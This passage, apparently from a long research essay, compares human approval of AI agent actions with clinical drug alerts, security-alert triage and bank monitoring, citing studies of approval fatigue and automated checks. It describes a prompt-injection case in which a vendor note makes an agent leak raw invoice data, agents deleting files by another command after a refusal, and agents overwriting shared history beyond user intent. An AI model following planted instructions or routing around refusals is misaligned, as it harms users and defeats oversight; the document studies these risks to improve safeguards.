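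Clinicians complied with 29% of alerts at the hospital with tiered alerts and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%. The presentation slide *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates* shows that the 100% resulted from the hard block, so it doesn't measure clinicians' attention. Alarmingly, clinicians at the other hospital overrode about two-thirds of the alerts for the most dangerous drug combinations.

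The moderately severe alerts are better evidence about attention, since clinicians at both hospitals could override them. Clinicians accepted 29% of these alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other. Fewer interruptions may have left clinicians at the first hospital less tired of alerts, but the comparison wasn't randomized, and the hospitals' doctors or patients may have differed in other ways. Paterno and colleagues measured compliance, not harm, so we don't know whether any patient needed a combination that the hard block stopped.

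*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* covers a larger recent dataset from a specialty hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders, the lowest level, stopped 0.99%. Reminders made up 42% of all alerts but only about 1% of the prescriptions stopped. Removing them would have spared staff some 52,000 messages but let through the 517 prescriptions they stopped. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious the problems with those prescriptions were.

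### A block that delayed treatment

One remedy for clinicians clicking past soft warnings is to make the warnings harder to override. Researchers at two academic hospitals in Philadelphia tested this for the warfarin and antibiotic pair in a randomised trial that began in August 2006. They assigned 1,981 clinicians either to a "nearly hard stop" or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. According to Penn Medicine, the health system where the trial took place, the nearly hard stop blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

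An alert counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the nearly-hard-stop group, 111 of 194 alerts succeeded (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%). According to Penn Medicine, the ethics board had initially rejected the trial because it thought the block would obviously work and that denying it to the control group would be unethical.

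The same board stopped the trial after six months. Four patients in the nearly-hard-stop group had needed treatment immediately but received it late. Two needed the antibiotic and two needed the warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine says the delays harmed none of the four, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Brian Strom, who led the trial, as saying that the block "actually hurt people".

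There were four delays and 111 successful stops, or about one delay for every 28 stops. Whether that is too many depends on how many serious bleeds the block prevented, but the trial mainly measured what clinicians ordered, not whether patients bled. The trial does show that a block can do harm even when it mostly stops the right orders. About 300 patients a year at the two hospitals still received both drugs after the trial, and for some of them, such as certain patients with HIV, the combination was justified.

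### Changed orders and healthier patients

Drug-interaction alerts seem to change what clinicians prescribe, but it is unclear whether they protect patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) covers seven randomised trials and one cohort study, with 43,413 patients in all, found in a search for controlled studies up to the end of 2024. Alerts roughly doubled the odds that clinicians changed their prescribing, though the confidence interval ran from almost no effect to a fourfold increase. The odds of the harmful interactions that the alerts targeted were 0.86 times as high with alerts (confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34), which is consistent with a benefit, no effect or some harm. Serious interactions are rare, so even 43,413 patients may be too few to detect a useful reduction.

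Better information may help more than a stronger warning. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (Gohil, 2024) reports a trial in 59 hospitals of prompts that took account of each patient's risk of infection with drug-resistant bacteria. Compared with routine efforts to limit antibiotics, the prompts led to 28.4% fewer days of broad-spectrum antibiotics early in patients' stays. Patients did not stay longer in hospital, and transfers to intensive care did not change. These prompts give doctors information about the patient, whereas a standard interaction alert repeats a fact about two drugs that the doctor may already know.

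### What carries over to an agent's approver

Like a clinician, an agent's approver answers many requests of little value and can proceed with one click. The approver's position is worse because every action raises a request, while the software in the review of 20 medicines raised an alert for only about one order in ten. In the earlier example of 25 bad actions among 5,000, only one request in 200 deserves refusal, whereas even among the alerts that doctors most often dismissed, about one in 14 was relevant.

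The findings on repeated alerts also apply to AI agents, but repeats are harder to identify. A hospital can reasonably suppress an alert that a doctor has already answered for the same patient and drug. Two requests from an agent may look just as similar but differ in an account number or folder name. An organisation that wants to stop asking for approval of repeated actions has to define what makes two actions the same.

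The Philadelphia trial is relevant to any rule that blocks an agent's most dangerous actions, and risk tiers usually start with such a rule. Someone has to be available to release a blocked action that turns out to be urgent, and the organisation should measure how long the release takes.

The reassuring finding that most overrides were appropriate is the one that applies least to AI agents. The doctor who overrode an alert had written the order, had usually examined the patient, and often had information that the software lacked, such as that the patient was about to stop taking the old blood thinner. The person approving an agent's action did not choose it and may not know the task or what the agent has done so far. If that person approves 90% of requests, we have no reason to assume they know something that justifies the approvals.

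An approver who did not write the order could also have an advantage, because they have no decision of their own to defend. But a person who knows less may defer to the machine. Ancker and colleagues found that nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, and suggested that less training in pharmacology might be one reason. Deferring to a drug alert stops the order, but an approver who defers to an agent lets its action through.

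Hospitals also have time to correct a bad override. In about a third of the overrides that the Boston pharmacists reviewed, the patient never received the drug. An agent usually carries out a command as soon as it is approved, so there may be no time to stop one approved by mistake.

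## Alert queues in security and money-laundering teams

Security analysts and bank staff who look for money laundering review alerts for much of the working day. This makes them a closer match for people hired to approve an AI agent's actions than doctors, who are interrupted by drug alerts while doing something else. Most of what the analysts and bank staff see is harmless too.

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. Its software searches records of activity for suspicious patterns and raises an alert when it finds a match for one of its rules. One classic rule looks for the words "drop table", a command that deletes part of a database, because attackers try to slip it into web forms. An analyst then triages the alert, which means finding out which machine it concerns, what was running there and whether the activity is continuing,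 then either closing the alert or escalating it for a fuller investigation.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes a security operations centre with an alert for "drop table", a database command that attackers can use to delete data. The alert also went off whenever one client sold a drop table, apparently a kind of folding furniture. The centre couldn't switch the rule off, because the next alert might be a real attack.

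Analysts in security operations centres (SOCs) process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and only a negligible share are real break-ins, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 SOC staff and interviewed 21 at seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms. Respondents who received more than 100,000 alerts a day worked in large organisations with fewer than 20 analysts. That is over 5,000 alerts per analyst a day, about the same load as the agent in our earlier example.

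The 99% in the paper's title is one interviewee's estimate. One survey respondent said that one alert in 100 was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. Alahmadi and colleagues found that most "false positives" were what one analyst called benign triggers, where the rule correctly detects what it was written to detect but there is a legitimate reason for it. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java fires constantly at companies that knowingly run them.

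An agent's requests would raise the same difficulty. The statement "This command deletes 400 files" may be accurate even when the deletion is routine, so the reviewer has to know what the files are for. Analysts often lack that kind of knowledge. One team investigated a flood of unusual network traffic and asked the networking staff at the next desks, who didn't know what it was either. The traffic came from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about.

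### How often analysts are right

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a security operations center (SOC) real alarms from that center. The employees correctly judged whether an alarm pointed to a real security problem in 83% of cases, but they could rarely justify their judgment correctly. An auditor may therefore learn little about the quality of reviewers' decisions from their written reasons. The sample is small, and people answering a researcher's questions are probably more careful than people nearing the end of a shift.

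AI agents now do triage as well. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent recognised 97.1% of real incidents and correctly dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. The paper puts experienced analysts at 85–90% and 70–80% respectively, but those figures come from general operational data rather than the same cases, so they are not directly comparable with the agent's.

Real incidents also made up 475 of the 794 cases in the agent's test, or 60%, a far higher share than in a working queue. If a SOC received 10,000 alerts and 10 were real, an agent with the same error rates would escalate nearly all of the 10, along with about 2,660 false alarms that somebody would have to read. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) has a similar limitation. One of its test sets had 50 real alerts and 50 false ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, correctly identified all the real ones and 46 of the false ones. In another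 set it identified four of five real alerts, but five are too few to say much about its miss rate.

### Why people miss rare things

When real threats are rare, people have more harmless items to read and also become worse at spotting the threats. Psychologists call this decline in detection the prevalence effect, where prevalence means the share of items that contain a target.

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In their artificial version of airport baggage screening, the miss rate rose fourfold when they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets in laboratory searches where at most one display in ten has a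 target.

Trained professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing a cancer, to the normal work of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. The additions raised the share of cancers in their work from about 0.3% to about 1%, and the radiologists didn't notice that these cases were unusual. They missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12% of the cancers on average. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

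The two settings differed in more than prevalence, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on the answer. If anything, that should have made them less careful, yet they missed fewer cancers. They also raised more false alarms (27% against 20%). This difference could be chance, but it fits the usual explanation that people who rarely see a target demand more evidence before they report one.

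The effect may be even stronger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from an app whose players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Each kind of bad action by an agent could easily be that rare. If one action in 200 is bad, a payment to a subtly altered account number may be one in several thousand.

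Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to haste: people get used to answering "nothing there", and miss far fewer targets if they can correct their last answer. This is a good reason to give an approver a few seconds to take back a click. But radiologists write reports rather than quickly pressing a key, so such slips probably don't explain the missed cancers. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) blame drifting attention. Letting people correct their answers would not help much with that.

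The effect is also hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists failed attempts, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. One study found that adding a second reader reduced the effect, but another found that it did not. Planting extra targets and giving feedback on them, much like a seeded test, helped in the paper's first experiment, in which 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. The later experiments suggest that this works only if the planted targets resemble the real ones.

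None of these people were reading security alerts or an agent's commands, and searching an image is different from weighing evidence. But the effect occurs even in experienced radiologists, so it may well occur in approvers too. In the earlier example, 25 of an agent's 5,000 daily actions are bad, a prevalence of 0.5%. A reviewer who missed 30% of them would let seven or eight through each day, compared with three at the laboratory miss rate of 12%.

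A better agent makes the reviewer less useful. Suppose an improved model takes only five bad actions a day, and the reviewer's miss rate rises to 50% because bad actions are now rarer. Two or three get through instead of seven or eight, so the company is better off. But the reviewer still does 5,000 checks a day and stops only two or three bad actions.

An organisation can raise the prevalence of real problems in the review queue by sending reviewers only the most suspicious items. It may then miss problems among the items it leaves out, a mistake for which an American bank paid heavily.

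### U.S. Bank's alert limits

American banks must watch for signs of money laundering and report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. As in a SOC, software raises alerts and people investigate them. The investigator either closes the alert or files a suspicious activity report.

U.S. Bank, then the country's fifth largest bank, set its software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, based on how many its investigators could handle, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). In 2012, the bank had about 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets. An employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels" and called this a risk.

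The bank knew the limits were causing it to miss suspicious activity because, from 2007 to April 2012, its investigators also examined a sample of transactions just below the cut-off. In November 2011 the staff concluded that, on average, half of those tested over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, gives a range from more than 25% to as much as 80% in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. If half the cases just below a cut-off deserve a report, the cut-off is clearly in the wrong place. Employees asked for more staff and a lower cut-off, but the bank stopped the tests instead.

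Another setting also blocked one set of rules from raising another alert on an account for 90 days after an earlier one, however suspicious the account's activity became. A review of three of these rules found that the block had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had repeatedly warned it not to fit its monitoring to the size of its staff. Bank officials concealed the limits from the OCC. The OCC had also told the bank to have someone independent validate the software. The validation document carried two names, but no one independent had checked the software. The manager in charge of the software had written the document himself and asked a colleague to sign it, assuring the colleague that he was "not making any representation" that he had validated anything.

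When the bank reviewed six-month samples of its past transactions, it generated 24,179 further alerts and filed 2,121 late reports, covering more than $700 million. The review also covered failures other than the alert limits, such as money transfers that the bank had never monitored. The authorities expected the bank to do this extra work even though most of it would have found nothing, since only about one in eleven of these alerts led to a report.

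In February 2018 the bank's parent, U.S. Bancorp, accepted a $528 million penalty in a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors agreed to drop two criminal charges after two years of compliance. The $528 million included $75 million for the OCC. FinCEN set its own penalty at $185 million but required only $70 million beyond what the bank was paying the other agencies. With the Federal Reserve's share, the total was $613 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). FinCEN later fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

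The bank's concealment made its position worse, but FinCEN also objected to the limits. It had already told the industry that it considered capping alerts according to staff numbers reckless. Banks may use thresholds, and could hardly monitor billions of transactions without them, but they must base the thresholds on risk and then hire enough people to handle the alerts.

A company that deploys a payments agent could make the same mistake without meaning any harm. Suppose its two reviewers can examine 100 payments a day, and it requires approval above £10,000 because that produces about 100 requests. The limit may be sensible, but the company has no evidence that it is. It would have to examine a sample of the payments below £10,000 to find out, and if too many were bad, lower the limit or hire more reviewers. Most agents' actions fall outside money-laundering law, so most companies would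 not face this charge. A regulator with a similar duty to enforce could still treat a threshold chosen to fit the reviewers' capacity as a violation, especially if the company had test results and ignored them.

### Reviewing AI that is usually right

Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders are starting to see a risk that staff who review AI output will overlook a model's mistakes because it is right most of the time. In a survey by the compliance company Wolters Kluwer (2026), 34% of respondents named automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, as the human factor that most threatened their AI safeguards. Another 27% named misaligned incentives, which are also a problem in security operations centers. Some centers judge analysts by how many alerts they close, while analysts at outside contractors told Alahmadi and colleagues that they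 escalate too much because they fear fines or looking incompetent.

These are opinions about a risk, not measurements of it. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's field experiment with recruiters, which the HBS AI Institute summarises, provides some support for them. It suggests that a more accurate AI doesn't necessarily improve the combined performance of a person and an AI, because the person may put in less effort.

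Commonwealth Bank of Australia favours "beneficial friction", meaning points in a workflow that prompt staff to think critically about the AI's output (CommBank, 2026). The kind of friction matters, because a forced wait did not remove the prevalence effect in the laboratory. A specific task, like the account-number comparison suggested earlier, is more likely to help, but it takes time, so it suits 100 requests a day much better than 5,000.

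### When a miss can't be undone

One objection to all these comparisons is that a false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes, while an agent's bad action may wipe a database for good. If missing a bad action can do that much harm, the company should perhaps accept any number of unnecessary checks.

Checking a single action can be worth the cost. Suppose a check costs 50p of the reviewer's time, one action in 200 is bad, a bad action does £1,000 of damage, and the reviewer catches 70% of bad actions. Each check then prevents £3.50 of damage on average (£1,000 × 0.7 ÷ 200), seven times what it costs.

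Each harmless item in the queue makes the reviewer more likely to miss the dangerous ones. Suppose 500 of an agent's 5,000 actions are flagged as risky, and these include 24 of the 25 bad ones. A reviewer who checks all 5,000 and misses 30% of the bad actions stops 17 or 18. If they check only the 500 and their miss rate falls to 20%, they stop about 19 while reviewing a tenth as many actions. These miss rates are invented. If the rate fell by less than about three percentage points, reviewing everything would stop more bad actions. The company would have to measure how much a shorter queue lowers its own reviewers' miss rate.

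High stakes don't reliably keep people alert either. The radiologists knew that a missed cancer could kill someone. Security teams also face misses that they can't undo. In 2013, attackers installed software at the American retailer Target to steal its customers' card details. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a new $1.6 million detection system raised the alarm, and that analysts in Bangalore escalated it to Target's SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The system could have deleted the software automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. Many SOCs do the same because false alarms are so common that they don't trust a machine to act alone.

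## Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents, which write and change software, provide the most direct evidence on per-action approval, because many of them already stop and wait for a person to approve an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 could ask a user to approve individual operations. The approver is normally the programmer who set the task, so this is a check by one person rather than dual control. A second approver, however, would probably read the same prompts in the same way.

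### How the agent asks

Suppose a programmer tells an agent to fix a failing test. The agent has to read the code, edit it, run the test and perhaps download a missing package. Anthropic's Claude Code has a Manual mode for reviewing every action, in which the agent can only read without approval, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Before most file edits, commands and network connections, the program shows the programmer the proposed action and waits. The programmer can allow it, refuse it, or allow it and turn off prompts for similar commands.

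OpenAI's Codex asks for permission less often because it runs the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where the agent can edit the project's files and run commands freely. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent asks only when it needs to go outside the sandbox, for example to reach a blocked website or change a file elsewhere on the machine.

The number of approval requests depends heavily on which actions an agent may take without asking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex, of which 720 would have interrupted a person. *Aegis OS* (2026) covers 52 real sessions with 28,087 actions. Under common rules, which let an agent edit project files and run a few familiar commands, 8,016 of those actions (28.5%) would still have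 needed approval, or about 154 per session. An agent that takes 5,000 actions a day would make 360 requests at the rate in OpenAI's sample and about 1,430 at the rate in *Aegis OS*.

Many permission prompts are hard to judge. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt showed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. It also offered to stop asking about that editing command in future. A short prompt can be just as hard to judge. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it allows everything in a script that the prompt doesn't show.

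Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and problems with user review were a factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt told them too little (some had both problems). People publish such reports when something goes wrong, so the counts don't show how often approval fails, but the reports do show how serious the harm can be. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the incidents involved a loss that nobody could fully undo.

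### How users respond

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gave the figure as 93%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a user who read each prompt carefully would also have approved nearly all of them.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic puts rules that allow any command at 5%, and rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive, at another 43%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with "python".

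These users may have decided that the risk was small, but some just wanted the prompts to go away. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" to dismiss prompts, and only three read them carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and argues that a product shouldn't treat them as evidence that the user wants the same decision next time.

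Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the others it was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Code review checks what the agent produced, but a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

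About 70% of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents. For six of the seven kinds of action in the survey, developers working on systems whose failure could injure people reported approving without close review more often than others did. The answers were self-reported, and the sample wasn't representative. Still, a hospital or bank can't assume that high stakes make its programmers read prompts carefully.

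Users are much more critical of plans. Claude Code can describe what it intends to do before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans. A rejection may only mean that the user would prefer a different design, so this figure doesn't measure how often users catch mistakes. But users clearly can reject the same product's proposals when they are able to judge them. The developers in the survey stepped in most often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a poor approach (54%). Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason.

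### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic's August 2026 study used a seeded test to measure how often people stop a dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured.

Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

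The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
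| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic did not report a combined catch rate for the person and the automatic check, but it can be calculated from the table. If either could veto a command, they would stop 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. That is about 0.6 percentage points more than the automatic check alone.

The testers were least useful when the check failed. They stopped 15% of the commands that the check also stopped, but only 5% (six of 116) of those it missed. The commands it missed may have been harder for anyone to recognise.

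We calculate that under ordinary dual control, two approvers like these would stop about 25% of the dangerous commands if their misses were independent (1 − 0.864²). If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, roughly that of the nurses in the 2026 double-checking trial, they would stop about 19%. It would take around 15 independent approvers to match the automatic check.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's rate stayed flat. If two independent approvers each stopped 5% of dangerous commands, together they would stop about one in ten. Someone who handles 360 requests over an eight-hour day reaches the fiftieth after a little more than an hour.

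Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but it may not be the only one. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who clicked through quickly may have reached more prompts, in which case some of the late group would have been careless from the start.

### How far the study can be trusted

Anthropic tested its own product, and it had a reason to want fewer prompts because they slow down an agent it sells. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post that reuses Anthropic's title, Willison (2026) accepts that people who click "OK" every few steps won't be safe, but he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He also notes that the check would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

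The testers weren't working on their own code, and programmers would probably check a command more carefully if it could delete their own work. But a tester saw a dangerous command within one session, while a real user may go through thousands of prompts without seeing one, and people miss more of what they're looking for when it is rare. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so 13.6% shouldn't be taken as the catch rate at any particular company.

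Indiscriminate blocking doesn't explain the 89% catch rate, although a checker that refused every request would have scored 100%. The August results don't include false alarms, but Anthropic reported in its March post that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents.

The kind of command matters more. The August commands were clearly dangerous, but many real mistakes are less obvious. In another test described in the March post, an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions by agents that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent would overwrite the project's shared history. *Do User-Authored Permission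 Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites a benchmark in which automatic permission systems also missed some dangerous steps after deliberately ambiguous requests.

The user has an advantage here because they know what they meant by "clean up". A test built on obvious dangers gives them little chance to use that knowledge. Once the software has found that a command deletes something, asking the user only whether they intended the deletion might be a better use of their attention.

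Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

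This comparison uses real work, but it wasn't randomized. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so its users had chosen it. Programmers may have kept manual approval for work on live systems, where an agent can do more damage, and that alone could produce a gap. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often agents cause serious harm overall.

Wang and colleagues found no product that relied on an automatic check, but Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer one. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for interactive sessions on every plan, except at organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Sessions there start in Manual mode unless someone has chosen another setting, so by default programmers see the kind of prompt that the testers usually approved.

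Anthropic warns in the same documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. It still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. This advice is consistent with the study if people review only a few changes and do so carefully. The testers' results are a reason not to make the same person approve every small step as well.

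### Harmless steps that add up to a forbidden result

A careful reader can still approve something harmful if the harm isn't visible in the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an ordinary accounting example.

A user asks an agent to check suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". An attacker has hidden instructions in a vendor's note that the agent reads. The agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. A few steps later, it asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. If the user clicks "allow", the auditor receives the data that the user said to leave out.

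Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative failure, which someone can detect only by connecting the request with earlier steps. In this case, that person would have to know where the file's contents came from and remember the original restriction. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself.

Many such combinations are possible with payments. Suppose a company requires two people to approve any payment above £10,000, and its agent pays the same supplier £8,000 five times. Each payment is within the limit, but £40,000 has left the account without a second approval. Or the agent changes a supplier's account number in the company's records on Monday, apparently as routine maintenance, and pays a genuine invoice from that supplier on Friday. An approver who checks Friday's payment against those records will find that the account numbers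 match.

Separation of duties would normally prevent that second sequence, but an agent that does both jobs removes the separation. Two approvers won't restore it if each request shows them only one step. Splitting the queue between them to save time could make the problem worse, because one might approve the new account number and the other the payment.

Software has the same difficulty when it checks one step at a time. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records an agent's actions and which files it makes from which others. With this history, the monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, compared with 16 when they removed its memory of earlier steps. Human approvers may remember some earlier steps, but after a few hundred requests they are unlikely to remember where each file came from.

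Refusing a single step may not prevent the result. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are built to look for another way forward after a refusal. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that were blocked from using the usual delete command and deleted the file with another command. An approver who has refused the deletion once has to recognise that the new request would do the same thing. OpenAI tries to limit this in Codex by instructing the agent not to pursue a refused outcome through a workaround, and by stopping it after repeated refusals, but these refusals come from an automatic reviewer, not a person.

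### What the approver sees

Since the missing information is mostly in the earlier steps, a better prompt could include them. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, six safe and six unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. Each volunteer used one of four designs, with 20 people per design.

The plain prompt briefly described the action. Another design added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The chronological log also showed the user's original instructions and every earlier step. The linked design contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the likely result. In the invoice example, it quoted the restriction to summary totals and stated, just above the buttons, that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows". The approver could open the steps that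 supported this statement.

| Design | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Linked evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With linked evidence, the volunteers approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as with the plain prompt, but they took twice as long. They also refused 14.2% of the safe requests, compared with 8.3%. Their overall accuracy still rose from 68.3% to 80.8%, so they weren't just refusing more of everything.

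Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether linking the evidence helps more than listing the same facts in order. After adjustment, the volunteers approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with linked evidence than with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The linked design seemed to save about five seconds per decision, so it may be worth using even if it prevents no more mistakes than the log.

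In the most complex cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either design. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and that a diagram might work better.

The volunteers with the plain prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The two groups faced different tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the direction of the gap is consistent with research on rare targets. The volunteers only had to review requests, half of which were bad, while the testers were busy with a coding task and met one bad command among many harmless ones. Approvers in a company would be in a situation more like the testers', so even with linked evidence they would probably miss more than 24% of unsafe requests.

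The extra time is manageable only if the agent doesn't ask for approval too often. At 33 seconds each, 360 requests would take one approver about 3.3 hours a day. Approving all 5,000 actions would take 46 hours, and twice that with two approvers.

For catching honest mistakes, one approver with linked evidence might be better than two with plain prompts, and either arrangement takes about 33 seconds of reviewing time. Volunteers with linked evidence, each reviewing alone, approved 24% of the unsafe requests. By calculation from the volunteers' results, two people with plain prompts would both approve about 30% (0.55²) if their misses were independent. The real figure would probably be higher, since two people tend to miss the same things. A single approver offers no protection if that person is dishonest, so a company worried about theft would need two approvers, both with linked evidence.

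The evidence must also be accurate. Hossain and colleagues took it from a record of the agent's operations, not the agent's own account of them. That avoids the priming that misled the approvers at Citibank, but it makes both approvers dependent on the record. In a separate test of 120 unsafe requests, the monitor missed seven violations and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge another six. An approver who learns that evidence is missing can ask for it, but if the monitor misses a violation, both approvers may see the same reassuring screen and click "allow".

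## Code review when an agent writes the code

A coding agent may run hundreds of commands to produce one change to a program. Many companies require a second person to check the change, which is maker-checker applied to software. A developer submits the change as a pull request, a colleague compares the new code with the old, and no one can merge it into the main version until the colleague approves. This takes much less work than approving each command, because one decision covers the result of all of them.

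### Why auditors rely on a second developer

Software calculates most of the figures in a large company's accounts. An auditor who tests the billing program in March can rely on that test in November only if nobody could have changed the program alone in between. A developer who could do so might add an error to every invoice by mistake, or deliberately divert a few pence from each. Auditors of financial reports therefore usually check a sample of changes for approval by someone other than the author.

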